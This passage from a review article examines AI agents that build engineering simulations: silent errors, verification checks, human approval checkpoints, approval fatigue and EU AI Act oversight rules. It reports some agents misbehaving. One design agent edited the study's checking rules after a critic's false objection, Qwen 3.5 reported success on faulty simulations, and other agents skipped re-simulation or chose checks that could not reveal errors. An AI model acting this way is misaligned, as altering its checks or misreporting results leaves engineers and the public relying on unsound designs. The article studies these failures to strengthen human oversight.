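| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with the reference model | All, by definition | None, by definition | 32 |

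The result of 16 out of 30 overstates how well the behavioural checks work. The researchers wrote the checks after seeing how the agents failed, and the check for work at stopped stations alone accounts for 15 of the 16. The Little's law check caught the other one by luck. It flagged a model that used the wrong time unit, but only because the test run was too short for the law to hold. The result of 11 out of 45 on planted defects is probably a better guide to how such checks perform on unforeseen errors, although planted defects may differ from the mistakes agents make.

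The behavioural checks also flagged more sound models (21) than faulty ones (16). Most of these false alarms came from the Little's law check on one task with a large queue at the entrance, where many parts had not yet left when the short test run ended. Longer test runs would presumably prevent most of them.

The agents' work counted as wrong only if it failed the comparison with the reference model, so the planted defects are the only way to measure how much the comparison misses. It missed 13 of the 45, presumably because they changed the results by less than the permitted margins. For example, a buffer with the wrong capacity makes little difference if it rarely fills up.

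### The operator's break and the doubled demand

The 30 silent errors had only a few causes:

| Error | Attempts | Flagged by the behavioural checks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Demand doubled twice | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 | 1, by luck |
| Priority rule that nobody had asked for | 2 | 0 |
| Forklift handled parts differently from the specification | 1 | 0 |

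In the first case, an operator served two stations and took breaks. The agents stopped the stations during breaks but not the operator. If a part was in progress, the operator stayed assigned to it, and the software counted the break as working time. As a result, the operator appeared to be busy 94% of the time, when the correct figure was 88%. The throughput and queues were correct, so a manager might have missed the error and hired a second operator unnecessarily.

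Both Claude models made this mistake, in 15 of 18 attempts at the task. The comparison with the reference detected it because 94 is about 7% more than 88, which exceeds the 5% margin. With shorter breaks, the error might have fallen within the margin.

The agents that wrote ordinary program code instead of using SimuLean did not make the mistake in three attempts at the same task. Their instructions defined an operator as busy only when working on a part. The change of tool could also explain the difference, but defining each measure in the brief takes only one sentence.

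In the second case, the agents were given an existing factory model and told that "demand has doubled". The factory model already included this increase, but in all nine attempts across both Claude models, the agents doubled demand again. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira class the specification as ambiguous, and a human engineer could easily have read it the same way as the agents.

No check on the model alone could have found this error, because parts flow and queues form as they should in a factory with four times the original demand. The reference model exposed the error only because the people who built it knew what they had meant. A company would not normally have such a reference. If it asked the same AI agent to build a second model as a check, it would probably get the same doubling again and take the agreement as confirmation.

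The errors with time units show that a wrong model can still produce a useful recommendation. Two agents read minutes as hours, so their modelled factories produced one-sixtieth of the correct output, yet both agents found the best way to distribute the buffer space. A reviewer who looked only at the recommendation would have been right to approve it, but anyone who used the same model to forecast deliveries would have been badly misled.

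None of the agents asked a question about its task, but nobody was there to answer. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest having the agent list the ambiguities in a request before it starts building. They did not test this, but a stated assumption such as "I took the demand in the existing model as the old demand" would have let a person correct the error quickly.

### An error in a published expert model

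The welding workshop that the agents rebuilt makes steel joints for the foundations of offshore wind turbines. Lamas-Rodríguez and colleagues had designed it with FlexSim, a commercial simulator, and published the results. Pernas-Álvarez, who co-authored that model, wrote the specification from it. Nine agents then built the workshop independently, six in SimuLean and three as program code.

The three code models agreed closely with each other, but each foundation took about 6% longer in the code models than in the published model. Nearly the same gap in all three suggested a cause other than an agent's mistake, and a stage-by-stage search found an error in the published model. It reserved the crane in the wrong part of the building while workers fitted short tubes to a larger tube.

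The researchers corrected the published model and the crane rule in the specification. They also changed two of the specification's rules on moving materials to match the published model. Nine more agents then built the workshop from the new specification:

| Model | Working days per foundation, before | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 4.84 | 4.98 |
| Agents' code models | 5.11–5.14 | 5.00 |
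| Agents' SimuLean models | 4.86–5.12 | 4.96–5.00 |

The final agreement to within 0.4% is impressive, but it partly reflects the changes to the specification. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had matched a corrected model that nobody had used to revise their instructions.

An error of 3% matters to the workshop's owner. The target was one foundation a week, or about five working days. The published model seemed to meet it with a small margin, but the corrected one meets it in only about half of its simulated runs. The error also affected the advice, since one of the first agents named the cutting station and its crane as the bottleneck because the faulty rule in its instructions kept that crane busy.

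Scoring the first nine models only against the published one would have ranked them badly. Some of the models closest to the published result came from agents that had knowingly simplified some rules, while the code models, which followed the specification exactly, would have scored worst. A human expert's model is therefore a reasonable first reference, but it does not define the right answer. Pernas-Álvarez also made an error in each of two small benchmark models he built by hand, entering an average time in a field meant for a rate, and had to correct both.

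However, the agents did not simply outperform the experts, since they built the wrong crane rule into their models without flagging it. The disagreement between models helped because it showed that at least one of them was wrong. It did not show which one, so someone still had to look for the cause.

Evidence from each model's own behaviour would not have been enough. The busy hours of the welder, the robot, the cutting station and the inspectors matched the original data in every model, including the published one. The agents had also tested their own SimuLean models and corrected two to five real faults in each, such as a crane that waited at a full workstation.

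An agent needed about 14 minutes and US$2 to build and study the workshop in code, so a second simulation model is affordable for most important decisions. The second model is most useful if a different person interprets the brief and a different language model builds from it, because two models based on the same interpretation would share its errors. For simple systems, checking against a formula is better still. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared 15 results of their reference models with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Twelve agreed within the expected random variation, and the other three were within 0.5%.

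### Agents that write their own simulation set-up

Starostina and colleagues wrote the stent's simulation set-up themselves because of a side test in which agents had to write their own for a simple problem. The researchers asked an agent, in plain language, to choose the widths of a metal bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or reducing the pulling force. The best answer is a uniform width, because a bar strains most where it is thin. The agent also had to write the simulation input, the objective, the limits and the program that read the results.

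Five of the six language models measured what the task asked for in 10 of their 11 sessions, and in 9 of those they found the uniform bar. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, produced a sound study in only one of nine sessions. In five sessions it never got its first design to run, though three of these came before the researchers fixed how the simulator's error messages reached the model.

In the remaining three sessions, Qwen 3.5 accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. The faults were an elastic material (which springs back fully instead of deforming permanently), a pulling force of zero, and no strain. Simple physical checks would catch the last two, because stretching a metal bar takes force and produces strain. An elastic bar is consistent with the laws of mechanics, so to catch the first fault, software would have to compare the simulated material with the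 one in the brief.

Qwen 3.5 could do some design work. When the researchers supplied the simulation set-up for a different problem, the shape of a single stent crown, it reduced the peak strain by about 10% in both of its complete sessions. A team could therefore give a weaker model a design task without letting it set up the simulation. The results for the stronger models are encouraging but come from an easy problem, and GPT-6 Astra attempted it only once.

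The researchers could recognise the false successes because they knew the best bar in advance. A team that wants an agent to set up its own simulations could first test it on a similar problem whose answer is known. If the agent misses that answer, nobody should trust its set-up for the real part.

Agents should also be unable to change the rules used to check their work. In one session on the stent crown, a second AI agent, acting as critic, raised a false objection to the volume formula. The design agent accepted the objection, edited the study's rules and stopped following the official formula. Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by letting agents read the results of physical checks but not alter them.

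### Checks that agents skip or ignore

Once an agent changes a design, the earlier simulation results are out of date. *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (Zhu, Tong and Ren, 2026) tested whether agents run a new simulation after such a change.

Five Qwen models received eight invented cases in which a valve in a gas-processing line let out gas at too low a pressure. The agent could change the valve's setting and request a simulation, and it could always see whether the design had changed since the last simulation. In half of the runs, the instructions also required the agent to request a new simulation immediately after changing a design that had failed a test.

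| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent simulated its first change before making another | 94 of 120 | 32 of 120 |
| Agent finished with a design that passed a new simulation | 95 of 120 | 35 of 120 |

The experiment mainly measures whether the models obey an instruction. A run counted as a success only if it included a new simulation, which accounts for part of the gap in the second row. The experiment does show that telling an agent its results are out of date is often not enough to make it run a new simulation. Even a direct instruction was unreliable. With the instruction, one model simulated its first change in only 1 of 24 runs, while the largest model did so in 21 of 24, up from 0 of 24 without it.

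Neither version had software that enforced the rule. Such software could block submission of any design that had changed since its last simulation, whether or not the model followed the rule. Requiring a simulation after every edit would be excessive when each one takes two hours, as for the stent, but no design should reach a reviewer with results from an earlier version.

An agent can also run a check, see it fail and carry on. In *OSWorld-Science*, Claude Opus 5 tried to add an extension to a program for analysing medical images by copying a file into a folder it had guessed. At step 19, it opened the menu where the new command should have appeared, but the command was missing. It kept reinstalling the extension and restarting the program, and the menu was still unchanged at step 98. The run ended at step 100 without any output. Software that stopped the run after the same check had failed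 several times would have saved most of this work.

Agents sometimes choose checks that cannot reveal the error. In another task from *OSWorld-Science*, Claude Fable 5.1 had to align a radar image with a photograph of the same area. It fitted the alignment to four matched points and reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels. But it had measured the error at those same four points, where the error was bound to be small. At 104 other points, the average error was 216 pixels.

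A third run failed in a similar way. Claude Opus 5 misread part of a molecule's three-dimensional structure, then tested its answer by converting it to other file formats and back. Every conversion preserved the mistake. Likewise, an agent that reran its bracket simulation ten times with a load of 3 newtons would get 0.13 mm every time. These failures come from single runs with scientific software, so they do not show how often design agents make such mistakes, but they are a good reason to let someone other than the agent choose the checks.

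### Errors that remain for a person

Half of the silent errors in SimuLean came from how the agents read or applied the specification. If the brief lists loads, materials and capacities as data, software can compare them with those in the model. But software cannot determine what "demand has doubled" refers to, and a second AI agent may misread the phrase in the same way, so someone who knows what the client meant has to read the agent's assumptions.

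Errors in the brief are even harder to catch. All six checks can pass on a bracket that bends when someone leans on it, because a reference model built from the same brief would also use 30 newtons. They can also all pass when the simulation leaves out an effect, such as the stent's crimping.

People also have to interpret the results of the checks. When two models disagree, a reviewer must find out which is wrong, and the workshop shows that it may be the experts' model. The reviewer must also decide whether a model flagged by a behavioural check is faulty or the test run was too short. This is possible only if the report identifies the check that failed, the version of the design it tested and the numbers it compared.

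## Choosing where a person must approve the work

A team has to choose where a design agent must stop for a person's approval. Before the agent builds anything, a reviewer can correct one of its assumptions in a sentence. The same correction after fifteen simulations may make all the results useless. But early review cannot catch later errors, and if the agent stopped after every step, it would save its engineers little time.

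### Five possible checkpoints

In the order of the work, the usual places to stop are these:

| Checkpoint | What the person decides | What starts the review |
|---|---|---|
| Problem specification | Whether the agent has understood the task | Always happens, before planning |
| Plan | Whether the method suits the task | Always happens, before modelling |
| A step the agent is unsure of | Which option or value to use | The agent asks |
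| A step where the agent is stuck | Whether to go on, change course or stop | Software counts failed attempts |
| Release for manufacture or construction | Whether to commit money and accept the risk | Always happens, before anyone builds the design |

Fixed checkpoints take a person's time on every run, including runs without mistakes. Reviews that the agent requests take less time, but they are weakest against errors the agent doesn't notice. An agent that confidently misreads its brief has no reason to ask for a review, just as none of SimuLean's agents asked about the demand they wrongly doubled.

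Software can count failed attempts without relying on the agent's judgement, and it can apply other rules of this kind. For example, it could stop the work when two models disagree, or when a result differs from the agent's prediction by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.015 on its strain measure, the stent agent would have had to stop after trying wider crown tips, because its prediction for that change was wrong by 0.019.

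### How MarkovSim involves the engineer

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system with both fixed and requested reviews. The system sets up and runs finite-element simulations in Abaqus, a commercial program. One agent formulates the task, another plans the analysis and a third carries it out. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The task-formulation agent compares the engineer's request with a checklist and asks about anything missing or ambiguous. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a request to model a cube under compression, which didn't specify the size, material or load. Without the task-formulation stage, a language model immediately wrote a 193-line program for a steel cube with 10 mm edges, compressed by 0.5 mm. The task-formulation agent asked seven questions before anyone built a model. Several asked the engineer to confirm an assumption, such as that the bottom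 face is fully fixed and cannot spread sideways. This affects the result because a cube that cannot spread at its base is stiffer and has higher stresses there. An engineer can spot a wrong assumption much more easily in a short list than in the middle of a program.

At this stage, the agent asks only for what it needs to choose a method, such as the shape, materials, loads and supports. It asks later about details such as the exact parameters of a material model. Lei and colleagues want to avoid overwhelming the engineer at the start, and point out that a detailed specification usually emerges as the work progresses. Planning begins once the engineer has confirmed the specification.

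The planning agent then divides the analysis into steps and asks about any decision that the specification leaves open. For each step, the plan gives an objective, the modelling operations with their values, and a way to verify the result. An engineer who reads the plan can object to an unsuitable element type before the agent builds anything on it, and can see in advance what the agent will accept as proof that a step succeeded. No simulation runs until the engineer approves the plan.

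The third agent builds one step at a time on a temporary copy of the model and keeps the changes only if they pass its checks. It consults the engineer under two conditions:

- It is uncertain, or it considers a decision important enough to need engineering judgement.
- A step still fails after a fixed number of attempts. The engineer can then allow more attempts, end the run or discuss the problem.

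### What the reviewer corrected

Lei and colleagues ran each of six benchmark problems three times. In 16 of the 18 runs, the result was within 10% of the published answer.

An AI proxy rather than a human played the engineer in these reviews. It was based on Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than the one under test, and did not know the published answers. A supervising agent checked its decisions before passing them on. Each review used a fresh copy of the proxy with no memory of earlier reviews, so it could not become bored or careless as a person might. The study therefore shows where a capable reviewer found something to correct, but not how well people would review the same work.

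The proxy carried out 134 reviews, about seven per run. It approved the work in 107 of them (79.9%) and made a correction in the other 27. A problem about the buckling of an L-shaped bracket needed three or four corrections in every run, while a tapered beam bending under its own weight needed none in three runs. A company that gives every project the same amount of review will probably review problems like the beam more than necessary and problems like the bracket too little.

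All 27 corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the geometry implied by a drawing, and none concerned the software. This is plausible, because a program that fails to run gives the agent an error message, while a load in the wrong direction may not. But the set-up also made this result likely, because the proxy could see the agent's scripts but was told to approve the work or correct its intent. A reviewer asked to criticise the scripts might have found faults in them too.

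The two failed runs show different weaknesses. In one, on a sheet with a hot spot, the agent reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign. This is a serious error because the sign normally distinguishes tension from compression, yet both the agent's own checks and the proxy missed it. An extra checkpoint would have helped only if the reviewer had looked more carefully.

In the other failed run, two steps used inconsistent units. Each step looked correct on its own, and the agent noticed the mismatch only when it extracted the results from an almost complete model, so it could not have asked for help earlier. Its attempted repair damaged the model, and the run ended without an answer. Lei and colleagues recommend automatic checks that compare steps with each other, which seems a better remedy here than another human review.

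Plan approval has limits too. Eight faults got past the agent's checks on the step that caused them and into the accepted model. Four occurred because the agent did not follow the plan, and two because steps conflicted with each other. Only the remaining two were in the plan itself, which lacked a detail that a later step turned out to need. A perfect reviewer of plans would probably have prevented about a quarter of these faults.

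### Approval points in factory and aerospace work

In *LLM-driven discrete-event simulation*, Schmitt, Gegenmantel and colleagues (2026) use a fixed sequence of language-model roles to adapt a hand-written factory model. According to Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, the sequence has two mandatory human checkpoints, and another language model inspects the work. Schmitt and colleagues report 21 runs on two industrial cases, and they compared the first model in each case with one in a commercial simulator. The comparison is a useful test of those two models but gives little evidence of how many errors the checkpoints caught.

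A system can also have more approval points than its evaluation tests. Reider, Döring and colleagues (2026), in *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation*, built agents that turn a factory's records into a simulation. The user must confirm a report after each of four phases:

- what each column of the records means
- how the machines and product routes fit together
- how long operations take and how often machines fail
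- whether the finished simulation code matches the earlier reports

The agents also refer findings to the user when they have little confidence in them. In preparatory runs, an operator explained only what the data meant and ignored the agents' questions about important modelling decisions. Reider and colleagues then added these explanations to the agents' instructions and ran the system without a person, so that no human modelling skill could influence the results. This is a fair way to test the agents, but the results do not show what the four confirmations contribute.

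The simulations were fairly accurate for individual operations but less accurate for the factory as a whole, partly because the agents misinterpreted the effect of the records starting and stopping at particular times. Someone who knew how the factory recorded its data might have corrected this when confirming a report, but only if the report had mentioned it.

The clearest aerospace case comes from GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine components in Sweden. In *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), an agent prepares the loads for a strength analysis of the structure at the rear of an engine's turbine. The engineer approves a plan at the start and checks the results at the end. The test case imitated a new set of loads from the engine's manufacturer, with four changes:

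- The file had a different format.
- It used imperial units in place of metric ones.
- It called two attachment points "right" and "left", where the earlier file had "starboard" and "port".
- The manufacturer wanted all forces in one direction multiplied by 1.04.

A conventional script would stop at the new format, and the new names would make the later simulation fail. The units and the correction factor are more dangerous, because an error in either would produce no warning. Someone who read pounds of force as newtons, for example, would understate every load by a factor of about 4.4.

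One engineer asked the agent for a plan. The agent read the company's instructions and the files, found all four changes and explained in seven steps how it would handle them. The engineer approved the plan, let the agent work and then inspected its script and output. A second engineer, who had not used such agents before, requested one step at a time and inspected each result before going on. Both engineers ended up with the same correct files, and ten further runs without an engineer also passed every check.

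The case shows that approval points can fit into certified engineering work, and that a plan is a good place for an agent to report what has changed since the last job. It does not show that the engineers would have caught a mistake, because neither received a faulty plan or result. The identical output is therefore not evidence against the second engineer's closer supervision, which also taught that engineer how the task and the tool worked. With only two participants, the comparison can only illustrate the two styles.

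Some models change too quickly for a person to approve every version. Lekshmi P and Karanjkar (2026), who build simulations that follow a running factory, say that human oversight often conflicts with adapting a model in real time. A person could instead approve the rules for updating the model and the range within which each value may change.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide where to put a checkpoint. Let *p* be the chance that a step contains an error, *d* the chance that the reviewer detects it, *S* the cost saved by finding it now, and *R* the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile on average if

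*p* × *d* × *S* > *R*

Suppose an agent has planned a series of simulations. Correcting a wrongly placed support takes one hour before the simulations run and 37 hours afterward, so finding the error early saves 36 hours. If the chance of an error is 0.15 and the reviewer would detect it with a probability of 0.6, the review saves 0.15 × 0.6 × 36 = 3.2 hours on average, which easily justifies spending an hour on it. For a routine step with an error chance of only 0.02, the average saving falls to 0.4 hours, less than the hour the review takes.

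The saving, *S*, depends on when the error would otherwise be found. If an automatic check would find it within minutes, *S* is close to zero and an engineer does not need to look for it. Teams should also convert all costs to money, because an hour of waiting for a simulation is usually cheaper than an hour of an engineer's work.

A team can estimate the product of *p* and *d* from its records without knowing either value exactly, because the product is the share of reviews that end in a justified correction. In MarkovSim, that share was about 0.20, if all the proxy's corrections were justified. At this rate, a half-hour review saves time on average when a correction saves more than 2.5 hours. The share should come from the team's own reviewers and similar steps, because an average over beams and brackets would be inaccurate for both.

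The calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose the reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound steps and each objection wastes two hours. On the routine step, false alarms waste 0.98 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours on average, nearly half of the gain. On the riskier plan, they waste slightly less, which is small compared with the gain of 3.2 hours.

A second review of the same plan is also worth less than the first. If the first reviewer finds 60% of errors, the chance that one remains is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, and a second reviewer with the same detection rate gains 0.06 × 0.6 × 36 = 1.3 hours. This estimate is optimistic, because the errors that one engineer overlooks are probably harder for the next one to find.

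### Irreversible steps and choices of value

The rule uses averages, which suits mistakes that waste a few days of work, because gains and losses even out over many reviews. It works poorly for irreversible steps, such as releasing a part that could injure someone.

Suppose a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault at release, a reviewer has a 60% chance of detecting that fault, and the company puts the damage at €10 million. The expected gain from a review is then €600, so if the review costs €5,000, the company would skip it under the rule. But no company can tell from its records whether the chance of a fault is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500, and at 1 in 500 the expected gain would be €12,000. No later checkpoint could make up for a mistake, either. The company also saves the cost of the review, while the injury falls on someone else who never agreed to the exchange.

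Release for manufacture or construction should therefore always need a person's approval, as should any earlier irreversible step, such as ordering expensive tooling or sending drawings to a supplier who will start work at once.

Choices of value need review even when there is no chance of error, because they can favour one person over another. Suppose an agent has to choose between a lighter vacuum cleaner and a quieter one, and both meet every limit. Neither choice is a mistake, so a review gains nothing by the rule, but the lighter one favours the owner and the quieter one favours the neighbour. The person who approves the choice needs the authority to decide between them, and may not be the engineer who checks the simulations.

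People also seem to mind when agents make morally significant decisions alone. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 106 papers, cites a study in which giving an agent more autonomy in such decisions reduced people's trust and their sense of control. A design team that hopes stakeholders will accept its product has reason to take this finding seriously, even though lower trust does not prove that the agents decided badly.

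An agent may not recognise a value judgement, so software should trigger the review. The software can stop the work whenever the agent proposes to change an objective, a weight or a limit, or has to choose between designs that are each better on a different criterion.

### Approval fatigue

The detection rate *d* may also fall as the number of reviews rises, because people who face many requests tend to approve them with less and less thought, a tendency called approval fatigue. If fatigue lowered the detection rate in the example from 0.6 to 0.2, the gain from reviewing the plan would drop from 3.2 hours to 1.1. An unnecessary checkpoint therefore takes time and can also make people less careful at the necessary ones.

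Most of the recent evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or submit changes for approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how approval rates changed as people repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code. The rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points for Devin. It changed by no more than 2 points for Codex and Cursor, but few people had reviewed those agents' work repeatedly.

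Approval rates could have risen because the code got better. To check this, the study examined people who had reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than any one agent. This is consistent with approval fatigue but does not establish it, because hardly anyone had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison, and all the agents may have improved over the same period.

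Developers' own accounts support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. Repeated approval is therefore not good evidence that someone trusts an agent, because they may have approved requests only to get on with the work.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents that work on users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the user was approving. Incident reports cannot show how often automatic approval goes well, so these numbers do not measure its risk, but they do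 show that unclear requests are a separate problem.

People who approve fewer actions may still oversee an agent closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced routine approvals with watching the work and stepping in. This would be harder in engineering, where a simulation may run overnight with nobody watching.

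MarkovSim asked for about seven reviews per run, each on a substantial question, so reviewers should tire less than they would with hundreds of small permission requests. But a design engineer supervising ten such runs would have about 70 reviews, and four out of five would probably end in approval. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues worry that agents could replace the problem-solving engineers enjoy with exhausting supervision, as some software engineers already report.

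One remedy is for a person to approve a plan once instead of approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and finds that plans and previews of changes give users the most information, while most requests in commercial products show only a command. Varying the scrutiny with the risk of each action is the only method in the comparison that is claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and no commercial product had adopted it.

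Standing permissions also reduce interruptions, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's warning that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. An engineer might allow an agent to change any wall thickness by up to 1 mm, with a thick outer casing in mind. The same permission would let the agent halve a 2 mm rib that carries the main load. Permissions for design agents should therefore name the part and the version of the brief they apply to.

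The wording of a request also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user can undo an action. A design agent that asks only "Run job 14?" gives the engineer almost no information. It would be better for the agent to explain that it wants to raise the bracket's load from 30 to 45 newtons because people may lean on it, that this departs from the approved brief, and that the engineer can restore the previous version at any time before the tooling order goes out.

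## Giving the reviewer the power and duty to intervene

An engineer who receives such a request can fully understand it, disagree with it and still be unable to stop the tooling order. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

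### Four conditions for effective oversight

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. A person who can only watch lacks it, and so does one who has only a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. If the purchasing software orders the tooling as soon as the agent submits the wall bracket design, the engineer's "reject" button is a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still a real one, so an engineer who could hold the bracket back, but would miss a trade fair by doing so, has causal power.

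Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. For a design reviewer, that includes knowing what the agent changed, what the simulation leaves out, how people will use the part and what happens after a rejection. For example, a reviewer who approves a new version of the magnesium stent based on its strain and dimensions has no reason to ask about the crimping force if they don't know that the simulation omits crimping.

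Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A reviewer can lose it through exhaustion, approval fatigue, or work too dull for any normal person to keep concentrating on. An engineer in that state may approve a design unread, despite having the authority to reject it and all the files needed to find the fault.

A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks and gives due weight to the interests of users and other stakeholders. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring and also pick the best candidates, duties that can conflict. A design reviewer who also runs the project might lose a bonus if the release is late. That would give them a reason not to stop it, even if they can see the fault in the bracket and have the power to act.

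Paperwork can have a similar effect. Having to explain their decisions may make people more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that this can backfire if reviewers have to file a report whenever they overrule the system. Approving is then less work than rejecting. Requiring written reasons for both decisions removes the difference.

Sterz and colleagues argue for these conditions but do not test them. They also do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the system and the risk. The list is therefore useful for finding what a review process lacks, but not for ranking two processes. If a company responded to the premature tooling order by training its engineer, the engineer would know more but still lack the power to intervene.

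### Oversight by more than one person

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions but shift attention from the individual reviewer to the organisation. They divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when an engineer approves or rejects one bracket.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases. Someone who reads a year of corrections may notice that the agent keeps confusing mass with weight, and can change its instructions or add an automatic check.
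- Compliance oversight makes sure that the company meets its legal and contractual duties, for example that no part went to the factory without the required approval.

If a company relies only on the reviewing engineer for oversight, the engineer will correct the same error again and again, because they have no authority over the agent.

The framework also sets out three conditions for noticing a problem: the information must be available, and the reviewer must detect it and interpret it correctly. If the agent again enters the bracket's load as 3 newtons instead of 30, the figure may be missing from the review file, buried on page 40, or visible to a reviewer who does not realize it is far too low. These failures call for a fuller file, a better layout and a better-qualified reviewer, respectively.

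Another change is that Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer may meet all four conditions on paper but still miss most faults, in which case the oversight has failed by this definition.

The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two people shared the duty of oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The researchers did not test whether using the template reduces harm, and none of the four cases concerned engineering design.

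Gaube and colleagues also warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise that oversight needs. An engineer who has not sized a bracket for five years is less likely to see at a glance that 3 newtons is absurd. Companies therefore have a reason to let reviewers keep doing some design work.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, which is normally the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able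 to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. They add that Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, while the Act contains little about intentions. They also note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for design review because an engineer could interpret the bracket's sag correctly without questioning the 30-newton load, which was an input.

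Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

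### Whether a design agent falls under Article 14

Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not product design. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product.

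The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as part of the regulated product. A design agent is not part of the product it designs, so it probably falls outside Article 14 even when that product is a medical device. This is an inference, since none of the guidelines' examples on regulated products is a design tool, and the guidelines are still a consultation draft. The agent probably remains outside Article 14 despite the July 2026 amendments, which state that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. Read alone, that would cover an agent that designs a weak stent, but the Act still defines a safety component as a component of a product or of an AI system, and the agent is not a component of the stent.

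The product that the agent designs can fall under Article 14 only if it contains AI. These cases show where the boundaries probably lie:

| AI system | High-risk? | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that designs a stent | Probably not, since it is not part of the stent | No |
| Agent sold for fitting implants to individual patients | Possibly, if the law treats the software itself as a medical device that needs outside assessment | If so, from 2 August 2028 |
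| Combustion control in a gas boiler, whose failure could produce carbon monoxide | Yes, if the boiler needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near | Yes, if the machinery needs outside assessment | Not directly |
| Agent that plans a production line and assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour | Probably, as a use in employment | From 2 December 2027 |

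The camera system is an exception because the July amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. On the production line, presenting planning and task assignment as separate steps would probably not help the provider, because the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

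Leaving out the stent agent makes some sense, since a stent has to pass the same medical assessment whoever or whatever designed it. But that assessment examines the finished device, and Article 14 would not oblige the manufacturer to give its reviewing engineer enough time, the agent's records or the authority to say no.

### What an engineer's signature certifies

Licensed engineers had a duty to intervene long before AI. Each US state licenses engineers and requires a licensed engineer to sign and seal certain documents, such as the plans for a public building. The Model Law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, a template for state laws, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. An engineer who seals a drawing certifies that they prepared it or had responsible charge of it, and accepts professional responsibility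 for its content. If a fault emerges, the usual question is whether the engineer took the care that a competent colleague would have taken, since the seal does not guarantee a faultless design.

According to a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, such control requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion. Reviewing documents that others have prepared, without involvement in the design, is not enough. A single checkpoint when a design agent's work is released would therefore probably not amount to responsible charge, however careful the review. An engineer who confirmed the specification, approved the plan and settled questions along the way would have a much better claim to it.

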